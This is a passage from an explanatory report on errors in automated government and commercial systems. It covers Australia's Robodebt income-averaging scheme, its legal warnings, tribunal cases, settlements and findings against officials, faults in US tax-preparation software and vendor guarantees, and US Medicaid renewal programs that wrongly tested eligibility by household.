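In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Human Services could therefore expect most debts to go through by default, which is roughly what happened. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. By then the department had been sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year.

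The penalty rested on the same assumption as the debt. Human Services could charge it only if a recipient had failed to report a change in income. Its lawyers seem to have assumed that if averaging showed a debt, the recipient must have failed to report something. The warehouse worker would have paid A$260 for misreporting, although she had reported every fortnight correctly. (Michigan's unemployment agency went further and made false findings of fraud.)

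### Why software tests would have passed it

Robodebt's error was in its specification. The Social Security Act based benefits on actual fortnightly income, but officials specified an average, which the program calculated as specified.

If a tester had used the warehouse worker as a test case, the program would have passed. Under the specification, she has A$500 in every fortnight and a debt of A$2,600, and the program returns A$2,600. It would have passed for any other recipient too. A parallel run with a second program written from the same specification would also have missed the fault. The tester could have exposed it only by working out her entitlement from the Act and her payslips, which gives a debt of zero.

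The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that recipients had already declared, and it treated certain allowances wrongly. It could also count the same earnings twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. For the warehouse worker, that would have doubled her recorded annual income to A$26,000 and raised the debt to A$5,850. Correcting the fault would have reduced the debt to A$2,600, none of which she owed. Human Services paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements and later resumed it with averaging still in place.

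The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017. In his report that April, he was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". This was true in the sense that the program applied its rules correctly to the data it had. He also wrongly concluded that the rules matched the legislation, after officials had misled him on that question.

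The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms of automated systems available to independent experts. The rules alone would have been enough to reveal Robodebt's conflict with the Act, which government lawyers spotted in 2014, before the online system existed.

### The warnings

Social Services had asked its lawyers to examine the proposal. They pointed out that the Act required actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. A former director in the department later told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white", SBS reported. According to LSJ, the journal of an Australian law society, there is no evidence that Social Services passed the advice on to Human Services at the time. But Social Services repeatedly told Human Services in January and February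 2015 that the law would have to change.

In February 2015 Human Services sent ministers an outline of the plan, which included the warning about legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary legal changes.

By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging or the legal risk. They wrote that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people involved in the scheme.

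The Royal Commission did not find it credible that the officials believed averaging was no longer part of the plan. The proposal still covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. A lawful version would have required Parliament to change the basis on which people had received their benefits, years afterwards, and the Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. It recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question.

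Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016. By December, newspapers were reporting plainly wrong debts, people who first heard of a debt from a collector, and the suicide of a young man. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that month, explaining why averaging produced false debts. The Royal Commission considers that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017. Instead, ministers defended it and criticised people who complained.

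Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that Human Services could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. The department gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the advice from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but said that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data. The plan had always given recipients that opportunity. The Ombudsman decided not to question the legality of averaging in his report, and the government cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

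More warnings followed in private. Human Services hired the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the system's problems but never took delivery of the firm's critical report. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. In March 2019 the government's solicitors reached a similar view of the debt in a Federal Court case. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence.

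On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. The detection lag was therefore more than four years, although the operator knew of the legal problem before it raised the first debt.

### Why tribunal losses did not stop the scheme

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a department's decision with its own. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the tribunal's president, reports that the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. The government lost roughly four out of five of these cases.

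The department suffered one of its clearest losses in March 2017 before Terry Carney, a law professor who was then a tribunal member and later wrote about the Amato case. Carney asked the department to address specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of the department's internal reviews, told the Royal Commission she had never read the ruling.

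A ruling at this level decided only the case in front of the tribunal. Human Services corrected that person's debt and kept using income averaging for everyone else. Hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the next person with the same problem could not cite them. Kyrou says the department should have told the tribunal about Carney's decision when it heard later cases, but it did not.

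The department could have appealed against every tribunal decision it lost, but it challenged none. Its lawyers generally concluded that the tribunal had made no legal error. An appeal would also have made the issue public, because the tribunal usually published its second-level decisions. In May 2018 one of the lawyers also recommended against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The department used the roughly 114 decisions in its favour to argue that tribunal members disagreed.

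The department could easily afford to lose appeals in private. Only 431 decisions went against it, about one for every thousand people with a debt. If each had cancelled a debt of average size, together they would have cost the government less than A$2 million, compared with the A$751 million it recovered. Few people appealed, partly because the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

No one in the two departments had the job of looking for a pattern in tribunal decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing these decisions and passing on what they showed. The head of the department had a legal duty to take relevant decisions into account but never heard about them.

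Robodebt only partly supports Hedden and Raghavan's argument that a single algorithm makes a bad pattern easier to trace. Tribunal members traced the false debts to averaging, and Carney did so within about six months of the full launch, but only the operator could stop the averaging.

The Federal Court was harder for the government to ignore because its rulings are public. When a recipient, Masterton, sued in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a ruling. Another recipient, Amato, had her debt cut to A$1.48, but her case continued. On 27 November 2019 the court made orders, with the government's agreement, that the decision that she owed a debt was wrong, according to *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) by Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her.

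A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions with important legal conclusions, can compel a department to attend a hearing, and has a panel whose rulings guide later cases. Its president must also report patterns of error to ministers. Kyrou is confident that these powers together would prevent another Robodebt, but he concedes that a department could still settle a case to avoid a panel ruling.

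A later dispute gives some reason for doubt. In August 2024 the old tribunal ruled against the way Social Services apportioned income in another set of debt calculations. That October the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead, though it did so publicly, which it had not done during Robodebt.

### Refunds and the first settlement

At first, welfare recipients paid for the scheme's errors. On the day the government announced the end of the scheme, Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action on behalf of everyone affected. They argued that the government had been unjustly enriched, meaning it had taken money it had no legal right to and had to return it. They also claimed damages for negligence.

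In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the unjust enrichment claim. The government then announced that it would refund what it had collected on debts based on averaged income and cancel what people had not yet paid.

The parties settled the class action in November 2020, and the Federal Court approved the agreement on 11 June 2021 (Murphy, 2021, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*). The government paid about A$112 million, which covered interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Shared among 381,000 people, this is less than A$300 each. The payment compensated people for part of the time they had been without their money, but not for distress, illness or other losses, such as an unpaid bill that grew while the government held someone's tax refund.

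The claimants had also alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, which could have led to higher damages, but they did not have the documents to prove it. The Royal Commission, which a new government set up in August 2022, obtained over 958,000 documents, and its hearings made many thousands of them public. The documents showed who had received which legal advice and what they did next.

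### Misfeasance in public office

In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They argued that no judge would have approved it if the new evidence had been available. They wanted to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which is the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. Beach sets out what a claimant has to prove:

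1. The act was invalid because it went beyond the official's powers.
2. A public officer carried it out in the supposed performance of public duties.
3. The officer knew that the act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also intended, foresaw or recklessly disregarded the harm to the claimant.
4. The act caused the claimant damage.

The government had already conceded in Amato's case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, which would have helped the claimants with the first point. The third is the hardest because it depends on what particular officials knew. An official who sincerely believed that averaging was legal would not have committed misfeasance, even if that belief was careless. For unjust enrichment, the claimants did not have to prove what any official knew.

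The claim named five senior officials, four from Human Services and one from Social Services. Beach thought the outcome of a trial would have depended mainly on their states of mind, and that the case was stronger for the period after the start of 2017, when the problems were apparent. He had little doubt that the government would have been liable for anything the officials had done wrong, since they were employees running a government programme for the government's benefit.

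The parties reached an agreement after mediation in July 2025, and no court decided the claim. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* states that the government did not admit liability.

### The settlement of 2026

Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, on top of the A$112 million from 2021. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) calls the settlement the country's largest from a class action.

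What people can claim depends on how the government calculated their debt and whether they paid it:

| Situation | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Paid all or part of a debt that rested wholly on averaging, or paid more than they owed after a recalculation | A$1,750 without further proof, or an individual assessment |
| Paid nothing, or paid no more than they owed after a recalculation | A$1,000 with proof of loss, or an individual assessment |
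| Answered the letter with their own income details, which the government used to calculate the debt | Nothing |
| Became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death | Individual assessment only |

If the warehouse worker had paid her debt, she would already have received her money back and a small share of the first settlement. She could now take the A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. An assessment can bring up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm that follows from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Other financial losses and aggravated damages have no fixed cap, but she would need evidence of them. Some members of the class action objected that people in severe hardship had been least able to see a doctor or keep records at the time.

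The settlement also required group members to register in response to a letter by March 2026, or by May if they were late. One member objected that vulnerable people would not realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, fewer than a third of the 433,000 who received an unlawful debt. Any compensation money left over goes back to the government.

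Omni Bridgeway, which had financed part of the case in return for a share of the proceeds, sought A$71.25 million. Beach allowed A$35 million, which leaves about A$440 million, or about A$3,500 for each of the 125,000 people. The company has since appealed (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to exempt the compensation payments from benefit rules, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the exemption, Centrelink could have counted the payments as income and reduced recipients' benefits.

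According to the evidence before Beach, the fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. The second date may slip. In October 2026, Services Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services, indicated on its page *New robodebt class action settlement* that the individual payments would not start until mid-2028.

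SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of all the unlawful debts and both settlements, so it probably includes about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected, as well as the A$751 million in refunds, which was the recipients' own money. The two settlements, which total as much as A$660 million, are a clearer measure of what Robodebt cost taxpayers, though they exclude the cost of running and investigating the scheme.

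### What happened to the officials

The settlement does not require any official to pay. In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission recommended several investigations into individuals. The chapter is now public and the investigations are complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 on the six people referred to it and found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

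The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, the former Human Services secretary Kathryn Campbell, its former chief counsel Annette Musolino, and Catherine Halbert, an official at Social Services. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison failed in his ministerial responsibility by allowing Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the warning about legislation had disappeared.

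The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors either. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used for a finding of corrupt conduct, and a criminal court could not have used key admissions from the investigation. The commission made no recommendations of its own because the government had already changed how it prepares budget proposals and how departments respond to the Ombudsman.

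## Errors in American tax-preparation software

Robodebt's false debts came from a government program. In the United States, taxpayers work out their own income tax, and many use a private company's software to do it. The taxpayer signs the return and must pay the correct tax, even if the software miscalculated it.

Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and H&R Block are two of the largest vendors. In 2012, 25 million people used TurboTax, and H&R Block typically handled nearly one in seven American returns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H&R Block error causing lengthy tax refund delays for customers*.

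### From the interview to the tax return

A return that a user files electronically goes through these steps:

1. The program interviews the user. It asks, for example, whether she owns a home or paid for college, and she types in figures from her employer and her bank.
2. The tax engine applies the rules to her answers, fills in the official forms and calculates what she owes or is due.
3. She reviews the return and submits it. The vendor converts it to a standard format and transmits it to the IRS and, in most cases, to her state's tax authority.
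4. Each authority's computers check the return and accept or reject it.
5. The authority processes the return and pays any refund.

Intuit's (2026) terms of service for the online version of TurboTax make the user responsible for confirming that the authorities accepted the return, and for mailing it on paper if they did not. The user also agrees to look for "obvious errors" before filing.

Tax software interviews users, so they don't need to know which forms to file, but they also don't see the rules. If a program never asks about college costs, a user may not learn that she could have claimed a credit, even if every figure on her return adds up.

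Vendors have to update their programs every year. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, reports in its *Review of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) that the IRS had to adapt its programs, forms and instructions to more than 100 changes lawmakers made to the tax code in 2025. Megan Denison, an administrator at the Oregon Department of Revenue, told reporters that the state finds something "not quite right" in commercial software every year, usually after a change in the law, according to the Bend Bulletin's *TurboTax error shrinks refunds for some Oregon income tax filers* (2024).

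### What acceptance tests can catch

Tax authorities can test a product before the filing season and check each return when it arrives. The Alabama Department of Revenue publishes the dates when it began testing and when it approved each product for business and trust returns. It began testing one form in a Thomson Reuters product on 16 October 2025 and approved it on 29 October. However, the department says it does not guarantee the accuracy of any product it has approved. The Iowa Department of Revenue also states in its product list, *Tax Year 2024 File for a Fee*, that the state is not responsible for vendors' errors.

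The disclaimers are realistic, because a test return exposes a fault only if the invented taxpayer's circumstances trigger it. Tests of the French benefits simulator missed its error with overseas families for this reason. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, and a tax interview has many more questions than that.

The IRS's computers check every return on arrival, but the check is shallow. It catches errors that are easy to detect, such as an empty required field or a total that does not match the figures above it. In early March 2026, for example, the IRS immediately rejected amended returns that people filed with TurboTax, so they knew at once that something was wrong. In the forum thread *Tried to file amended 2025 return via TurboTax* (2026), a TurboTax employee blamed a processing error and said it would be corrected on 6 March. In another thread,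 *Amended 2025 return rejected* (2026), a user reported on 7 March that the software had updated and the return had gone through.

A wrong number is harder to catch when it is in the right format. A couple named Busch paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest and entered that amount, but their software recorded it as $2,120,125, according to *Honest mistakes happen but a two million dollar difference in mortgage interest*, a post on the tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing. The IRS probably found the error later by automatically matching the return against other documents. This matching works for amounts that an employer, bank or lender reports separately. It is much less useful when a taxpayer fails to claim something, because the IRS may have no record of it.

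### The blank answer on Form 8863

Students and their parents use Form 8863 to claim tax credits for education. For the 2013 filing season, the IRS added questions to the form and changed how its computers read the answers. A blank had previously meant "no", according to the Los Angeles Times, but now the return had to contain an explicit "no". Some vendors' programs still left the field blank.

The IRS began accepting the form on 14 February. Hollingsworth reports in *IRS*, an Associated Press article, that about 660,000 returns were faulty, or 10% of the 6.6 million that claimed education credits. The fault affected only the American opportunity credit, which was worth up to $2,500 a year for the first four years of college.

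The fault came to light quickly because the IRS could not process these returns normally. All of them were filed between 14 and 22 February, which suggests that the vendors had corrected their programs by then. Reviewing the returns already filed took longer, and in a statement on 12 March the IRS warned of delays of up to six weeks.

H&R Block acknowledged that some of its customers were waiting for refunds but would not say how many. The Los Angeles Times puts the number at 600,000, which is doubtful because the IRS's total of 660,000 covered several vendors. The IRS declined to name the others (Ohlemacher, 2013, *Software glitch delays 660,000 tax refunds*). Intuit said that TurboTax had handled the form correctly.

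The IRS's change to the form triggered failures in several vendors' programs at the same time. A taxpayer who prepared the return in two programs and compared the refunds would not have found the error, because both programs calculated the refund correctly.

The delay hurt people who had already committed the money. Brandon Frank, an unemployed father of three in Michigan, told the Los Angeles Times that he had counted on his refund for rent and would probably have to go to a cash-advance lender. Other customers worried about their applications for college aid.

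### The missed deductions in Oregon

American taxpayers can subtract from their income either a fixed standard deduction or, by itemizing, the total of certain expenses, such as mortgage interest, gifts to charity and some medical costs. Since 2018 the federal standard deduction has been much larger, so fewer people gain by itemizing on their federal return, but many Oregonians still gain by itemizing on their state return.

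Suppose, for illustration, that a couple has $12,000 in expenses that Oregon lets them deduct, the state's standard deduction is $5,000, and its tax rate is 9%. If their program applies the standard deduction instead, they pay tax on an extra $7,000 of income, which costs them $630. Their federal return may still be correct.

TurboTax wrongly selected the standard deduction on some Oregon returns for 2023. Chuck Bradford, a retiree, noticed that his return had fewer deductions than the year before. He found a ticked box requesting the standard deduction even if itemizing would save him more. He had not ticked it, and correcting it saved him $700.

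The Bend Bulletin's account and Rogoway (2024), in *TurboTax Promises Refunds to Oregon Filers Whose Returns It Bungled*, give the sequence:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Users describe the fault on TurboTax's own forum |
| Early April | A Department of Revenue employee runs into it while preparing a relative's return; the state notifies Intuit, which says it cannot reproduce the fault |
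| 15 April | Filing deadline |
| 25 April | After new inquiries from the state and *The Oregonian* newspaper, Intuit acknowledges the fault in writing but does not yet have a fix |
| 6 May | Intuit begins to notify customers |
| 14 May | Intuit's target date for notifying everyone |

The detection lag was therefore at least several weeks, and the state's warning came before the deadline. If Intuit had acknowledged the fault then, people who had not yet filed could have checked the box themselves. A tax engine gives the same output for the same input, so a tester who cannot reproduce a reported fault has probably used different answers, settings or software versions. Bradford also tried to report the fault but could not find a clear way to contact the company.

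The tax authorities' checks would not have stopped these returns, because taking the standard deduction is legal, the forms were complete and the sums were right. Denison explained that if people do not itemize, the state never learns what they could have deducted, so it depended on Intuit to count the affected returns. The company at first said that few customers had the problem, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Some 12,000 Oregonians might be getting thousands of dollars in refunds* (2024), and later gave the state a figure of more than 12,000. It did not estimate how much they had overpaid. If each had overpaid $700, as Bradford did, the total would be about $8.4 million, but his case may not be typical.

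Customers had to do much of the work of correcting their returns. TurboTax's instructions for amending a return had 28 steps for the online version and 23 for the desktop version, which nearly all of the 12,000 customers had used. They then had to print the amended return and mail it, deliver it by hand or retype it into the state's free filing system, according to the Oregon Department of Revenue's *Taxpayers affected by TurboTax error can file amended state return*. Amended returns with errors or missing information could take up to six months to process. Taxpayers had three years to amend, and the state would keep the money of anyone who missed that deadline.

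A state that knows about a fault can at least warn the public. In March 2013 Minnesota told taxpayers not to use TurboTax until it was satisfied that Intuit had fixed the program. According to MPR News' *Minn. finds more TurboTax problems* (2013), Intuit said it had corrected everything and that about 10,000 customers had been affected. Four days later, according to MPR News' *State* (2013), Minnesota was still waiting for confirmation. It counted about 14,000 returns and about a dozen faults, including errors in a credit for married couples and in property tax refunds.

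### An error that favoured the taxpayer

Charlie Freret, a retired government lawyer in Virginia, prepared his tax documents on paper before entering the figures in TurboTax. The program counted his medical insurance premiums twice and overstated his refund by $600, according to the ABA Journal's *TurboTax Revises Software After Retired Lawyer Spots a Glitch*. Freret's paper calculation was in effect the second system in a parallel run.

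The fault, which counted health premiums twice, involved a tax form for retired federal workers and a similar one for their survivors. It arose only when health costs exceeded 7.5% of income, and Intuit thought it affected perhaps several thousand returns. A hypothetical retiree with an income of $40,000 can deduct medical costs above $3,000, which is 7.5% of her income. If she paid $4,000 in premiums, she should deduct $1,000, but counting the premiums twice raises her deduction to $5,000. At a tax rate of 15%, the extra $4,000 lowers her tax by $600.

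Freret reported the fault to Intuit, but the company issued no general warning. He then called the IRS and the Treasury Department, where auditors could not reproduce it. Intuit revised the program after he went to the press. Few people would have persisted that long to get a smaller refund. People who receive too much have little reason to question the result, and many will not know it is wrong, but they still owe the money if the IRS finds the error later.

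### Faults from the 2025 and 2026 seasons

A rounding error in TurboTax caused some people who took a lump sum from a retirement plan to pay too much tax on their 2024 returns, filed in 2025, and others to pay too little. Intuit admits on the TurboTax help page *How do I amend my 2024 return to edit Lump-Sum Distributions?* that the program rounded a percentage in the calculation. On $300,000, for example, rounding 33.4% to 33% lowers the result by $1,200, and rounding 33.6% to 34% raises it by the same amount. Intuit advised the customers it notified to amend their returns as soon as possible to avoid further penalties and interest on any unpaid tax.

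Such notices can arrive long after people file. In late October 2024, more than six months after the filing deadline, TurboTax emailed customers to say they might have overpaid because of an error in a clean-energy credit for second homes, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes (2024).

In 2026 TurboTax had trouble with how to treat New York's one-time inflation refund checks on state returns. The state had sent out 8.3 million of them the previous October, Newsday reports. Intuit temporarily blocked some electronic filings while it corrected the program, according to the radio station WPDH. Another station, 98.1 The Hawk, later reported that the company had lifted the hold. The block inconvenienced users, but it kept them from filing returns that they would have had to amend, as the Oregonians did.

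A typo in some of the New York tax department's own forms led to notices telling about 52,000 people that they would get a smaller refund or owed more tax, according to Market Realist's *NY Tax Refund Typo Leaves Thousands With Reduced Refunds, or Owing More*. The typo potentially affected early filers with incomes between $107,650 and $161,550 who had filed jointly or as surviving spouses. Competing vendors that programmed such a form exactly as issued would all have copied the typo.

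### Penalties and the "TurboTax defense"

When an error makes the tax on a return too low, the taxpayer owes the difference plus interest. The IRS may add an accuracy penalty of 20% of the underpayment. One ground for the penalty is a substantial understatement, which the U.S. Tax Court's *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011) defines as a shortfall of more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. If a program shows $20,000 in tax when the correct amount is $30,000, the shortfall is $10,000 and the penalty is $2,000. Freret's $600 would have been too small for a penalty on this ground.

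A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by proving reasonable cause and good faith. The court decides this case by case and usually gives most weight to how hard the person tried to get the tax right.

Many taxpayers have argued that using tax software meets this test. *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* (Marr, 2013), a law review note, traces the argument to Timothy Geithner's 2009 confirmation hearing as Treasury secretary. Geithner implied that TurboTax had caused mistakes in his returns, for which the IRS had waived the penalties. Others then tried what became known as the "TurboTax defense". A taxpayer named Lam, who had wrongly combined losses from her real estate business with unrelated ones, cited a Wikipedia article about Geithner. The Tax Court replied that she had misused the program and that the program had no flaw. A couple, the Anyikas, said that the software had miscalculated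 but offered no evidence.

The U.S. Tax Court also upheld the penalty in *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), where a couple blamed TurboTax for their improper claim to a homebuyer's credit but could not show a programming flaw or faulty instructions. In 2017 Barry Bulakites, an insurance consultant, blamed TurboTax for deductions that the IRS had disallowed, and he also lost, according to The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software*. The law firm Mitchell Williams reports in *The Case Against Do It Yourself Tax Returns* that the court repeated its view that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it".

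Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney, fared better in court. His wife had received interest from a trust, along with a tax form that neither of them had seen before. He upgraded to a more sophisticated version of his software and entered the trust's name and tax number correctly, but he made a mistake while copying the rest, and the interest did not appear on the return. He used the program's verification features and still missed the error. The IRS claimed $9,297 in tax and a penalty of $1,859. The court removed the penalty because Olsen had made one isolated mistake after a real effort to get the return right.

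Marr thinks the court should have upheld the penalty, partly because earlier cases supported that result and the software had not made an error. The court's opinion is not a precedent for other cases. In Wood LLP's *No More Laughing*, a tax lawyer argues that Olsen's case would have been even stronger if he had entered everything correctly and the program had made the error.

None of the taxpayers who lost proved a fault in the program, so their cases are a poor guide to how a court would treat someone who answered every question correctly and was harmed by a real fault. The Busches came closer, because they blamed a feature of the software for their $2 million deduction. The court agreed that people make honest mistakes, but the couple's failure to review the return undermined their defence, according to Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense*. A quick look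 would have revealed that error, but probably not a rounded percentage deep in a retirement calculation. A taxpayer with that problem would have a much better case, especially with a notice from the vendor admitting the fault.

### What the vendors reimburse

Intuit promises to reimburse penalties and interest that result solely from a calculation error in TurboTax. The customer still pays the tax. The promise does not cover errors in what the customer entered, later changes in the law, or costs that the customer could have avoided by amending the return after Intuit announced a correction. The customer must notify Intuit within 30 days of the penalty. On its claims page, TurboTax (2025) suggests that customers may want to pay the tax authority immediately while they wait for a decision on the claim.

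Intuit offers much less for a missed saving. If a customer amends a return with another tax preparation method, using the same information, and gets a larger refund, Intuit returns the price of the software, or pays $30 if the customer used a free version. The table applies the online terms to three invented errors of $1,000:

| Effect of the error | What the taxpayer bears | What Intuit pays under its guarantees |
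|---|---|---|
| Tax is $1,000 too low and the IRS finds out | The $1,000 | Any penalty and interest |
| Tax is $1,000 too high | The $1,000, unless an amended return recovers it | The price of the software |
| A correct refund of $1,000 arrives six weeks late | The delay and any cost of borrowing | Nothing |

Other vendors set similar limits. H&R Block reimburses up to $10,000 in penalties and interest when its program makes an "arithmetic error". A 20% penalty on a $50,000 underpayment would reach that limit before any interest. The company excludes penalties that result from a customer's choice not to claim a deduction or credit. For a missed refund, H&R Block's *We guarantee your maximum refund. And so much more* offers to refund the software fee and amend the return for free, but only if the customer claims in the calendar year in which they prepared the return. Someone who discovered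 an error like Oregon's the following January would be too late to claim, although the state would still accept an amended return.

FreeTaxUSA's *Accuracy Guarantee* also covers penalties and interest from calculation errors. Jackson Hewitt's *Lifetime Accuracy Guarantee* expressly excludes additional tax and smaller-than-expected refunds on returns that its staff prepare in person.

Leaving out additional tax is reasonable because the customer would have owed it even if the program had worked correctly, so the error caused only the penalty and the interest. This reasoning does not apply to a missed saving, since a correct program would have left the customer with more money. The vendor can reply that the tax authority will return the money if the customer amends the return, but the customer has to learn of the error in time and do the work.

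Intuit's terms make it hard for a customer to recover more than the guarantee offers. They limit the company's total liability to $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, and exclude liability for "anticipated savings", as far as the law allows. Customers must bring their claims individually, in arbitration or a small claims court, and few people would do this over a few hundred dollars. Robodebt's victims could combine their claims in a class action, which Intuit's terms do not allow.

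## The same error in separately run systems: Medicaid renewals and New Zealand holiday pay

A fault in one company's tax software normally doesn't affect people who use a competitor's program. Using many systems should therefore limit the harm from any one mistake, as long as the systems make different mistakes. In 2023 more than half of the American states, each with its own computer system, turned out to have made the same mistake, and about 420,000 people wrongly lost their health coverage. In New Zealand, public and private employers with separate payrolls miscalculated holiday pay for years.

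### One test for the whole household

Medicaid pays for health care for Americans on low incomes. States run it under federal rules, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees them. The related Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) covers children whose families earn somewhat too much for Medicaid. States normally check once a year who still qualifies, but during the pandemic Congress gave them extra money to keep everyone enrolled. Medicaid grew from about 64 million people to 86 million, according to *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. From 1 April 2023, states could remove people again.

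A renewal goes through up to three steps:

1. The state's program looks at data the state already has, such as wage records. If the data show that a person still qualifies, the program renews the coverage automatically.
2. If the data are not enough, the state sends a form and gives most people at least 30 days to return it.
3. If nobody returns the form, the state ends the coverage. Officials call this a procedural termination, because the state has not found that the person earns too much.

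Under federal rules, the automatic test in the first step must check each person separately. The faulty programs checked the household as a unit. If they could not renew one member, they sent a form to collect information about everyone, and everyone lost coverage if the household did not return it.

CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to every state, includes the example of Maria, aged 35, and her son John, aged 4. Their income is 200% of the federal poverty level. Their state covers adults up to 133% and children up to 210%. For a household of two in 2023, the poverty level was $19,720, which gives these amounts:

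| | Maria | John |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | $39,440 | $39,440 |
| Income limit | $26,228 | $41,412 |
| Automatic test | Cannot renew; the state sends a form | Renews |
| Correct result if Maria does not return the form | Loses coverage | Keeps coverage |
| Result under a household test if Maria does not return the form | Loses coverage | Loses coverage |

If Maria had returned the form, the state would have checked John's eligibility and probably kept him enrolled. The fault therefore harmed people only when a relative could not be renewed automatically and the family did not reply. But a parent who knows she earns too much has little reason to fill in the form, and may not realise that her son's coverage depends on it.

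Children were especially exposed because their income limits are higher. The median state limit for children was 255% of the poverty level, while most states set the limit for adults like Maria at 133% or lower. Adults could lose coverage in the same way. In another of CMS's examples, a couple and their daughter all have low enough incomes, but the state cannot verify some other fact about the father. A household test would put the mother's and daughter's coverage at risk too. In Massachusetts, the fault affected about 4,800 people, none of them children, according to *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors* (Lieb, 2023).

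### Discovery and repair

A CMS investigation uncovered the fault in August 2023, when it found several states testing eligibility by household, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). On 30 August, CMS told every state to check its program and report back by 13 September. On 21 September, it announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that 29 states and the District of Columbia had the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage.

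GAO later reported lower figures of 29 states and roughly 420,000 people, all of whom had their coverage back by January 2024. One of the 29 states had corrected the fault before anyone lost coverage. Nevada, Pennsylvania and New York had each initially estimated 70,000 people or more, but GAO's figures show only two states with over 50,000 reinstated, so at least one early estimate was probably too high. Even the final count may include some people like Maria, because CMS required states to reinstate the whole household if they could not quickly identify the right family members.

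The error was found about five months after the first removals in April, but the programming was probably much older. Cindy Beane, who ran West Virginia's Medicaid programme, told Lieb that if the rule had been clear, "we would have been doing it differently a long time ago". No one could lose coverage through the fault during the pandemic, because states were keeping everyone enrolled. The 420,000 do not include anyone who lost coverage this way before 2020.

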